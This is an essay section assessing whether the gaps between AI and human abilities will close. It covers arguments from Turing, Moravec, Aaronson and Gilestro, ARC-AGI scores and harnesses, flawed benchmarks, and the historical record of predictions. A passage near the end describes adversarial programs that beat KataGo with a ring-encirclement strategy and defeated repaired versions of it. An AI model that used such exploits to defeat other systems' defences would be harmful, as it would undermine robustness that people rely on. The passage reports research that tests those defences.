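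Future evidence could count against either side of that disagreement. If the gaps share a cause, an advance that closes one should shrink the others without separate work on each. If engineers gave a model effective continual learning, and it remembered every correction but was no better at handling an unfamiliar kitchen or choosing a research question, that would be strong evidence against a single missing ability. It would also be strong evidence against one if, over several years, the gaps closed one after another, each through its own data and equipment, and new gaps became steadily harder to find, because step 4 predicts that new gaps should keep appearing.

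LeCun's version can be tested more directly. He would be wrong that LLMs are a dead end if one extended along present lines learned to drive an unfamiliar type of vehicle from about 20 hours of practice, or to clear a stranger's table after watching someone do it once. If his own company, AMI, builds a system that predicts the physical world well but still needs thousands of attempts to load a dishwasher, he would also be wrong that a world model is the missing ability.

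## The reply that gaps close

In 1950, when only a handful of electronic computers existed, people were already listing things machines would never do. The mathematician Alan Turing collected some of their examples in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". They said no machine would be kind, have a sense of humour, learn from experience, use words properly, enjoy strawberries and cream, or do something really new.

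Turing noticed that people rarely gave reasons for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime. They are ugly, each serves a narrow purpose, and none is any use for a slightly different one, so the person concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing thought this was a poor sample, however large. He compared the reasoning to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

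He also attributed the machines' limits to how little most of them could store. Until shortly before he wrote, a memory of even a thousand digits had been rare. He argued that complaining that a machine's behaviour lacked variety was just another way of saying that it lacked memory. This strengthened his reply, because engineers were already building larger memories.

Turing had shown that the machines of 1950 were weak evidence that machines would never do certain things, but he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view. He thought the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and running the experiment. Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing, said the paper was meant more as propaganda than as a penetrating contribution to philosophy.

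Turing's reply has less force against a sceptic such as LeCun, who makes a claim about only one kind of machine and gives a reason for it. A critic has to answer that reason.

### Moravec's flood

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the reply its best-known image in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He imagined human abilities as a landscape in which the height of the ground represents how good people are at each task. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computer performance is water rising slowly over the landscape. It had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier and had reached the foothills by 1998. Moravec expected it to cover the peaks by about 2048.

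The image comes with a theory about the order in which gaps close. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes Moravec's explanation that the parts of the brain that handle perception and movement contain a billion years of evolutionary experience, while deliberate reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought". Walking feels easier to us than mathematics because we are much better at it.

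Machines could solve hard mathematical problems before any robot could learn to clear a table from one demonstration. LeCun used much the same contrast to embarrass people who announce superintelligence, and it does embarrass them, but this is also roughly the order that Moravec expected. Social interaction fits his theory less well, since GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in a text conversation while robots still did housework poorly.

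The image is persuasive partly because it assumes that AI progress, like water, has a single level that will eventually cover everything if it keeps rising. Moravec thought AI was like this because he believed that progress depended mainly on computing power. He estimated that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. But if some abilities need a method that nobody has found, faster computers alone will not produce them, and AI could lack them for a long time.

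### "Just" a machine

In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains about a "religion" he calls "justaism". Its followers say that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor or "justa" gigantic autocomplete, and conclude that AI overtaking people is a fantasy. One reader of his blog wrote that GPT doesn't interpret sentences but only seems to. Aaronson replied that in that case it won't change civilisation but will only seem to.

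Turing had met the same reaction. When he described how a machine might do one of the things on the list, people were unimpressed because they thought any mechanical method must be "really rather base".

Aaronson separates what machines will be able to do from whether they will truly think, and he points out that someone could answer yes to either question and no to the other. His joke therefore works only against people who draw conclusions about ability from the word "just". It does not apply to someone who accepts that AI may do everything we do but denies that AI thinks.

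A description of the mechanism can also be the start of a good argument if it leads to a prediction. LeCun's formula for compounding errors, for example, led to a prediction that people could check, although it turned out to be a poor one.

Aaronson also complains that people switch to a new test each time AI passes the last one, from chess to Go and then to the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. He had bet Ernest Davis, who reviewed Hofstadter's book, $100 that an AI would win a gold medal at the Olympiad by 2026. Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal performance in 2025.

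Aaronson also proposes a general thesis, which he calls falsifiable despite its "weasel phrases". He thinks it is only a matter of years before AI built by current methods matches or beats the best people at any game or contest, provided the contest has suitably objective rules and wasn't designed specifically to tell people from machines, and the AI has plenty of examples to learn from.

The phrase "a matter of years" makes the thesis hard to refute, since failure by any particular date would not contradict it. But the thesis's conditions matter more. They exclude open-ended research, which lacks objective rules, and learning from only a few examples, which several of the open gaps may have in common, so Aaronson's thesis and Marcus's diagnosis could both be true.

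Aaronson accepts that objective contests may not cover everything we care about. He imagines an AI that writes 5,000 new songs in the style of "Yesterday" and "Hey Jude". But the Beatles also changed what listeners wanted from music, which no scoring rule fixed beforehand could have measured.

### Three claims that people run together

*Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew a reply from a reader who had asked a language model what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The dog chased the cat but it got away". The model answered correctly every time. The reader complained that this felt like a "god of the gaps" situation, in which anything an LLM learns to do no longer counts.

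The first part of this reply gives evidence about a machine and the second criticizes people, but neither shows that the remaining gaps will close. Three claims are easily confused here, and each needs its own support.

**The next gap will probably close.** This claim generalises from past gaps, so it needs a fair list of them. A list made in hindsight will tend to favour the gaps that closed. Mitchell's is better because she is a sceptic and wrote it in 2021. She named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as long-promised technologies that had proved much harder than many people expected. Since then, chatbots have become fluent companions and driverless taxis have begun carrying passengers in some places, but no robot can yet take over the housework. Three cases are not many, but they give the claim some support.

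The claim that gaps will close is much weaker when it includes a date. Mitchell also lists failed predictions by optimists. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2019 Musk promised over a million fully self-driving cars within a year. Anyone who distrusts sceptics because their predictions failed should distrust these forecasters too.

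**All gaps will close.** A good record of past gaps closing is not enough to support this claim. If there were 20 independent gaps, each with a 95% chance of closing, the chance of all of them closing would be only about 36%. The gaps are probably not independent, but then anyone making the claim has to explain what connects them and why it will close them all. Moravec attempts this with his argument about computing power.

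To show that critics change their standards after the fact, we need evidence of what the same person said before and after a machine succeeded, as with Hofstadter and chess. We can't assume that experts in general do this. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) describes experiments in the 1960s in which automatic indexing of documents, based only on the words they contained, outperformed expert librarians. The researchers wrote that the results seemed to "offend against every canon on which we were trained as librarians", but they published them. Where critics have changed their standards, we have reason to distrust them, but their inconsistency isn't evidence of what machines will achieve.

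### The mimicry trap

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London who studies insect cognition, turns the complaint about critics into a philosophical argument. He describes a trap with three parts. An observer is committed to the view that some kind of being can't have a certain ability. The being then does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else. The observer calls the behavior imitation, and so keeps the original view.

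Gilestro's main historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who was writing sophisticated poetry by her early teens. In 1772 printers refused to publish her poems because they didn't believe an African woman could have written them. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind. He stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and that nothing in the debate about AI is comparable to the wrong done to Wheatley.

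One of his modern examples is a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, who asked six LLMs and a group of non-experts to judge the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while the people did no better than chance. Yet the researchers warned of an "illusion of knowledge" in the models and described the people as using different and less consistent indicators.

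Gilestro proposes a "concession test" for telling reasonable doubt from prejudice. Sceptics must commit to a measurable result that would change their minds before the evidence arrives. That result must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.

This is a useful test, and LeCun does fairly well on it. Years ago he named learning to drive in 20 hours and learning to clear a table in one attempt. Both are measurable, and he thinks ordinary young people can do them. Someone who says that machines will always lack "genuine understanding", whatever they do, fails the test. Gilestro does not claim that every sceptic is in the trap. He takes several grounds for doubt seriously, such as the lack of any connection between an LLM's words and perception or action.

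But the mimicry trap is only loosely connected to gaps. It concerns things that critics admit machines can do but then discount, whereas a gap is something machines can't yet do. Even if Gilestro is right about every case he discusses, robots still can't learn housework as quickly as children do.

His charge of double standards is also harder to prove than it looks. A high score on a law exam can predict a person's other abilities well but a machine's poorly, because a machine's abilities may not go together in the way that ours do. A critic can therefore ask the same question about both, namely what else a high score predicts, and get different answers.

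In the study of news sources, for example, the models may have read about the reputations of well-known outlets during training. Asking them about outlets founded after training would test this. Gilestro is right to object when a critic dismisses the result without proposing a test like this.

Gilestro has changed his mind about a similar objection, that a model may have seen the answers to a test in its training data. In an earlier version of the paper, he called this objection "unfalsifiable by design". In the later version, he accepts it when researchers look for overlap or use new problems, and rejects it only when no check would satisfy the critic. The later view is clearly better, because GPT-4 did poorly on programming problems newer than its training data, as the objection would lead us to expect.

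Emily Bender and colleagues used the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for systems that stitch words together without reference to meaning. Gilestro counts the continued use of the view that language models are such systems among the unfalsifiable positions, but he also thinks that evidence has refuted its simplest form. In one experiment, researchers trained a network only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, and then found an accurate model of the board inside it. If that result counts against the parrot view, the view was falsifiable, and the fault Gilestro has found lies with the people who won't give it up rather than with the claim itself.

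His last argument uses Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not assume more than we need. Suppose "real" understanding makes no difference to what a system does or to what anyone could find inside it. Then all possible evidence is equally likely with or without it, and we have no reason to believe that people have it and machines lack it. This is a good argument against anyone who defines understanding that way, but many sceptics don't. Marcus, for example, expects a system that has learned the rule "copy the input" to copy unfamiliar numbers correctly, which is easy to check.

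### The monkey and the moon

Hubert Dreyfus thought the idea that closing gaps leads to human-level AI rested on the first-step fallacy, a term that Mitchell traces to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early machine translation researcher. Dreyfus complained that researchers imagined they had been "inching along a continuum" towards AI ever since their first programs. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

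The analogy works because the monkey really is getting closer to the moon, and it could build up an excellent record by climbing one tree after another. From that record we could safely predict that it would climb the next tree, but not that it would land on the moon, which requires something other than climbing. In the same way, it is a fallacy to infer that all gaps will close because the next one probably will.

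Mitchell thinks people make this mistake whenever a machine does something impressive in a narrow field. IBM described Watson, its question-answering system, as "a first step into cognitive systems", and others had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which she argued that a chess computer's intelligence may differ significantly from the kind people use in everyday life. If so, improving a computer's chess would not necessarily improve its everyday intelligence.

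She also doubts whether some of the gaps have closed. Researchers tend to name a benchmark after the ability they hope it measures, such as reading comprehension. When a model then outscores the people who took the test, often online workers, journalists write headlines about computers reading better than humans. But the model may have used a shortcut, like the rulers in the skin-lesion photographs. Benchmarks would benefit from neutral names, which the computer scientist Drew McDermott recommended for parts of programs in 1976. He advised programmers who wanted to call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" to call it "G0034" instead, and to see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

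The best answer to the first-step objection is what the same method achieved next. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory was a poor guide to progress elsewhere. Mitchell also includes GPT-3 among her examples, because someone had called it a step towards general intelligence, but that example looks less convincing in hindsight. Aaronson points out that GPT-2 struggled with primary-school mathematics, while GPT-4 could probably pass most undergraduate mathematics and science courses that had no laboratory work. The two models differed mainly in computing power and training data. OpenAI did not have to build a new system for each subject.

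This is evidence that some steps lead a long way towards human-level AI, but not that they lead all the way. Most of the subjects in Aaronson's example involve written questions and answers, and a method could handle all of those and still fail at driving or housework. The analogy can't settle whether present methods are more like a tree or a rocket. Sceptics who use it still need to identify what present methods can't provide, as LeCun and Marcus try to do.

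### Changing the test honestly

Critics may raise their standards because they have learned something. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed chess as a challenge for machines because people generally thought skilful play required thinking. He expected brute force, a search through huge numbers of possible moves, to produce a weak player at best. Deep Blue, which could evaluate about 200 million positions a second, showed that he was wrong and so gave people a good reason to stop using chess as a test of thinking.

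Pothos and Widdows believe that brute force is not the main reason we hesitate to call Deep Blue intelligent. They argue that evolution produced the human brain by a kind of brute force too. The better reason is that Deep Blue could do only one thing, and we don't consider a person intelligent merely for excelling in a single domain. This explanation meets Gilestro's requirement that the same standard apply to people and machines.

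Their new standard is less convincing. They think that intelligence requires invention, inference, self-awareness and embodiment, and that chatbots' main limitations are that they have no body and apparently no self-awareness. But they also write that a good concept of intelligence should be able to recognise agents with no embodiment at all, which contradicts their own requirement. Requirements that exclude chatbots by definition make people suspect that sceptics choose their criteria to ensure that AI fails.

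*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, uses the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research programmes. In a progressive programme, revisions to the theory lead to successful new predictions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers who trusted Newton's theory proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. In a degenerating programme, revisions only accommodate what is already known, as when astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe added extra circles to the planets' orbits.

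The essay's example of a progressive programme is ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill at learning new tasks. After OpenAI's o3 model scored about 80% on the first version in late 2024, Chollet and his colleagues released a second version and then a third. The third tests whether a system can explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its own goals. When the essay appeared, leading models scored below 1% on it, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43%.

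The comparison with Neptune is slightly too generous to the benchmarks. Galle could have looked and found no planet, whereas someone designing a test can try many tasks and keep the ones that current models fail. A low score on such a test is therefore unsurprising. The comparison would be closer if models that did badly on the new test also did badly at unfamiliar work outside it, and if those that later passed it did much better at that work. Chollet defined the ability in 2019, when the best models scored around 5% on his first test, so he did not invent the definition to explain away o3's success. It is less clear how well a score on his puzzles predicts whether a system could learn a new job.

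## Which gaps have closed, how fast and by what means

François Chollet has proposed a way to tell when sceptics have run out of gaps. He wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". He wrote this just after OpenAI's o3 had done well on his first ARC-AGI benchmark.

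Under Chollet's criterion, sceptics may look for a new task whenever a machine passes the old one, provided that ordinary people find the new task easy. Its practical weakness is that nobody can prove that machines have no such tasks left to fail. People can only report that they searched and found none, and a half-hearted search would end too early. This hardly matters for now, because AGI has not arrived by this criterion if a task as easy for people as clearing a stranger's dinner table is still hard for robots.

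The ARC-AGI series records one such search, limited to on-screen puzzles. It is unusually informative because one organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, set the tasks, tested them on people and dated the results.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

A puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, producing the whole answer with every cell the right colour. In one of the public puzzles, the first grids contain irregular green lines on a black background. In the second grids, every area that a green line fully encloses has turned yellow, and everything else is unchanged. Most people see this rule almost at once.

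Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers does not help. The puzzles also require no language or general knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and enclosure. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the average human solving time at about 30 seconds.

Language models did badly at this for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although a program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations had reached about 20% in a 2020 competition. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

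ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules with several steps, and people needed about 300 seconds per puzzle. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30%. The version of o3 that OpenAI released was not the one he had tested, and it scored 3.0% at its medium setting, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

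The same post gives the average human score as 60%. The foundation also quotes 100% for humans, because at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. That figure describes what a group can solve between them, and few members of the group would solve every puzzle. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, well above the average person but below the group's 100%.

By then the foundation had released a third version, which replaces the grid puzzles with simple computer games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned earlier. People can finish most of the games in a few minutes.

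The scoring rewards economy as well as success. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system that plays these games, sets out the formula. For a game with *L* levels, of which the system completes the first *k*,

score = the smaller of A and B, where

A = (1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *L*)

B = [sum over completed levels of *l* × min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)] / (1 + 2 + … + *L*)

Here *l* is the level number, *h* is the number of moves in the human baseline for that level, and *a* is the number of moves the system made. The baseline comes from people playing the game for the first time. Later levels count for more. A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes fewer can earn a small bonus, but the total can't exceed the share of the game it completed.

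Because of the squared term, the percentages need careful reading. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it announced that people could solve every game and that the best AI systems scored below 1%. In a game with six levels, a system that finished only the first level, using a little over twice the baseline number of moves, would score 1%. A score below 1% was therefore bad, but it didn't mean the system could do nothing. A system that finished every level with about 26% more moves than the baseline would score only 63%.

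Scores rose quickly. About three months after GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, remarked at the time that if the trend on the chart continued, models would master the benchmark by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the new results the foundation published on December 4. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on the standard test with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100% under more generous conditions, so Alberto's extrapolation turned out to be a good guide.

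The table compares these results with those on two other well-known benchmarks. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematical problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of specialist questions from many academic fields.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Task sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (2024) | 97.5% (July 2026) | Same format throughout |
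| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026) | The later score comes from OpenAI's own table |
| ARC-AGI-2, open competition | 24% (2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) | Private puzzles, no internet access |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026), 81.2% (December 2026) | Standard test conditions |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 50 original problems, then 43 in a corrected set |
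| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 10% (January 2025) | 37.5% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) | About 3,000 questions, later cut to 2,500; no search tools |

ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months and ARC-AGI-3 less than a year. The times shortened partly because more people were trying. The first ARC competition, in 2020, attracted 913 teams and offered $20,000 in prizes, while the two competitions of 2026 attracted 8,466 teams and offered about $2 million. By then, the leading AI companies had also begun to publish their ARC scores when they released a model.

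Only the ARC rows concern the kind of gap Chollet describes. An ordinary person would score close to zero on FrontierMath, and no single expert could answer most of Humanity's Last Exam. Progress on those two benchmarks shows that machines are approaching, and sometimes passing, specialists in their own fields.

### Ability, practice and computation

Sceptics and optimists can disagree about why a benchmark score rose. Optimists think it rose because the models became more capable in general. There is good evidence for this in the case of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet argued that making GPT-4 bigger could not have produced o3's score, because models of that type retrieve patterns they have learned and can't combine them into something new. o3 writes out a long chain of reasoning, trying and discarding ideas before it answers. Models of this new type also became much better at programming and mathematics,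 as one would expect if the ability were general.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models that answer without such reasoning still did poorly on the first version as late as March 2026. Chollet's wrong-method claim, that more data and bigger networks would not close the gap, was therefore correct. But o3 is still a language model that produces one token after another, so anyone who concluded in 2023 that LLMs would never solve these puzzles was wrong.

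Success on the puzzles themselves is weaker evidence of general ability, because very narrow systems also do well on them. In 2025, ARC Prize gave an award to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about 7 million adjustable numbers, compared with many billions in large language models. It scored around 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and can do only this sort of puzzle. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. As with chess, passing the test therefore doesn't show general intelligence, even when the machine that passes has a good deal of it.

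Training on similar problems accounts for some of the gains. OpenAI told the foundation that it had trained the submitted version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The foundation had not tested a version without this training, so nobody could tell how much the training had helped.

The foundation later found a clue that ARC material had also reached Google's Gemini 3. Models receive the grids as rows of digits, and the prompt contained no reference to ARC or colours. Yet in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code. Gemini had seen enough similar material to recognise the format, but this does not show that it had seen the private test puzzles.

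A company could undermine a private test set without seeing it. It could ask a model to invent thousands of puzzles in the same style, have the model solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms as correct, and train on the reasoning behind them. After millions of such puzzles, an unfamiliar one will usually resemble something the model has practised. The foundation believes this has happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, whether or not anyone intended it. If so, the models did learn a skill, but a more specific one than the benchmark was supposed to measure.

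Opus 5 raises the same question about the third version. ARC Prize attributed the model's jump to 30.2% to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format had become public, and compares the result with Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It worked out the rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks training on games of a particular type would produce this pattern, although his test can't establish what Anthropic did. One game is weak evidence, but a private test that nobody has prepared for is the right way to investigate the question, and more benchmark developers should make this comparison.

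More computation helped too. o3 got its high score by making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, while a cheaper run made 6. The extra attempts added 11.8 percentage points and raised the cost from about $26 a puzzle to more than $4,500. The foundation had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. It designed the third version so that blind trial and error would fail, and checked that a million steps of random play could not get past any level after the introduction. Extra thinking does not lower the score, which counts only moves in the game. It also reduced Astra's total cost, because Astra needed fewer moves. With the standard software, Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort.

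As in programming and formal mathematics, a solver can check its work on the ARC puzzles. It can test a proposed rule on the example pairs before answering. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) identify the main theme of that year's entries as the "refinement loop", in which a system proposes a solution, sees where it goes wrong and tries again. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that reasoning models can automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. This supports the explanation that machines do best where feedback is quick and reliable.

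### Astra's two scores

On September 3, 2026, the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do during a test.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The standard one lets the model write notes and carry them from one move to the next, but discards the rest of its reasoning. The other, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, keeps the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it grows too long.

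With the adapter, Astra scored at least 98.4% at every effort level from medium to maximum. So when it did badly without the adapter, it was mainly because it lost what it had worked out, not because the games were too hard for it.

Software explains only part of Astra's 99.9% score, though Constantin (2026) attributes the result to it in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A weaker model with similar help did much worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on the same two features. The comparison is a little uncertain because OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a threefold increase, while the increase from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so those two figures may come from different sets of games. Sol still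 scored far below Astra, and the rest of the difference must lie mainly in the model.

Whether 99.9% should count depends on what the harness contributes. Chollet rules out software written for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general features available to every customer, as long as the company reports the settings and the cost. This distinction is sensible. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a hand-built harness that scored 97.1% on a game its makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. On the first game, its makers had done the part of the work that the test was meant to measure. Keeping a record of one's own reasoning is different, since people do it without effort and nobody considers it cheating.

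The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies. The order changes on that measure, where Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%, though Argon scores 97.5% with an adapter. But the better result is more relevant to whether a machine can do something that people can do, and it shows that this gap has closed. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

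According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote down the rules of each unfamiliar game as compact logical statements, invented a shorthand to keep track of the situation, and planned its moves from these notes. That is a world model by LeCun's definition, at least for a small world of coloured squares that change only when the player acts, so it counts against his view that LLMs plan badly because they lack a world model. The games don't test whether a model could do the same from video of a kitchen where things are moving.

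Difficulty with seeing, more than with planning, may also have held systems back. A language model receives a picture as 4,096 numbers, one for each cell. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) makes this case and describes a system that scored 16.53 in the official competition, where entrants had one graphics processor and nine hours. If this is right, part of the original gap came from giving systems pictures in an awkward form.

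The foundation is already preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. That may be a valuable benchmark, but it could stop testing Chollet's criterion, because inventing something new may not be easy for ordinary people. If the foundation can no longer find short screen puzzles that most people solve and models don't, the criterion will have been met for that kind of task, though not for tasks in general.

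### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Some gaps look narrower or wider than they are because the test is flawed. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of programming ability. It contains 500 real bugs from open-source software. A model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure.

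OpenAI's auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which is hard to avoid when the original fixes are public.

Faulty tests make models look worse than they are, while leaked answers make them look better. If a test accepts only the exact repair that the original programmers made, a model that remembers that repair will pass and one that finds a different correct repair will fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory. The earlier progress is still real, since a model that fixes hundreds of faults has learned to program, but the last few points are very weak evidence of further improvement.

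FrontierMath also had errors, and in June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems across the whole benchmark. A model with the right answer to a faulty problem would have lost the point, so the early score of about 5% may have been too low. With only 50 problems, 5% is two or three correct answers, and one more would have raised the score by two percentage points. OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, so its models' scores call for some caution. However, corrections alone cannot explain the rise to 97.6%, and OpenAI's models have since produced new mathematics that nobody could have leaked.

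Errors in the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam could make a gap appear to remain after it has closed. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers. If so, even an ideal expert would lose marks for correct answers. Sceptics should check for such errors before they treat the questions that models still get wrong on a benchmark as evidence of something machines can't do.

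### A weakness that survived repair

Go seemed the clearest example of a closed gap. After AlphaGo, programs became so strong that no professional could hope to beat them in normal play. But in 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to find positions in which KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, would blunder (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could easily beat the new program.

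The trick is to let KataGo form a ring around a group of stones and then to surround the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, though a human player of moderate strength would see it. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur well below professional level, learned the method and beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

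Go, a game widely considered settled, still contained a task that was easy for a competent amateur and hard for the machine. Nobody had found it because people tested the programs by playing good Go. KataGo had learned from millions of games against itself, and it rarely met this kind of position because neither side had any reason to create one. Marcus's copying network made the same sort of mistake with odd numbers.

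KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others. One repeatedly trained a new attacker and then trained KataGo against it, and the other used a different type of network. Some of the defences protected KataGo against known attacks. But when the researchers trained new attackers against each defended program, the attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring.

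The Go engineers knew exactly what was wrong and had a perfect simulator, a clear rule for who had won and as many practice games as they could run, but at best they fixed particular examples and left the underlying fault in place. This illustrates step 3 of the missing-ability argument and is the best evidence for it among the cases in this section. It also limits the claim that machines close every gap where feedback is plentiful. An opponent has to look for the weakness deliberately, and a program that loses to one odd strategy can still beat every professional who plays normally. Machines surpassed people at Go against opponents who play sensibly, but did not become reliable against everyone.

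### The record of predictions

Neither sceptics nor optimists have a good record on the predictions we can now check. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In the same speech he predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years, which was even more optimistic.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, Hubert Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess. This was a fair description of the programs he knew about, though he is often remembered as having said that computers would never play good chess. In 1967, MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, beat Dreyfus.

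Dreyfus's more important claim was that good players "zero in" on promising moves without counting through the alternatives, and that programs which relied on counting would run into trouble. He may have been right about people, but Deep Blue won by counting. He wrongly assumed that a machine had to play chess as people do. AlphaGo, which used a network to pick out promising moves, came closer to what he had described.

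Hinton's prediction about radiologists failed in a different way. Software did become good at finding signs of disease in scans, so he was partly right about the task, but he was wrong to generalize from that task to the whole job. Simon and Hinton were both leading experts in their field, which suggests that expertise in building machines does little to prevent wrong predictions about timing.

Marcus's claims can be tested in more detail because he publishes lists of specific failures. In January 2020 he gave GPT-2 simple passages to finish, including one in which someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another. GPT-2 gave the total as five. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried Marcus's published examples on later models, which got most of them right. Alexander concluded that making models larger would continue to fix such errors. Marcus replied that new ones were still easy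 to find.

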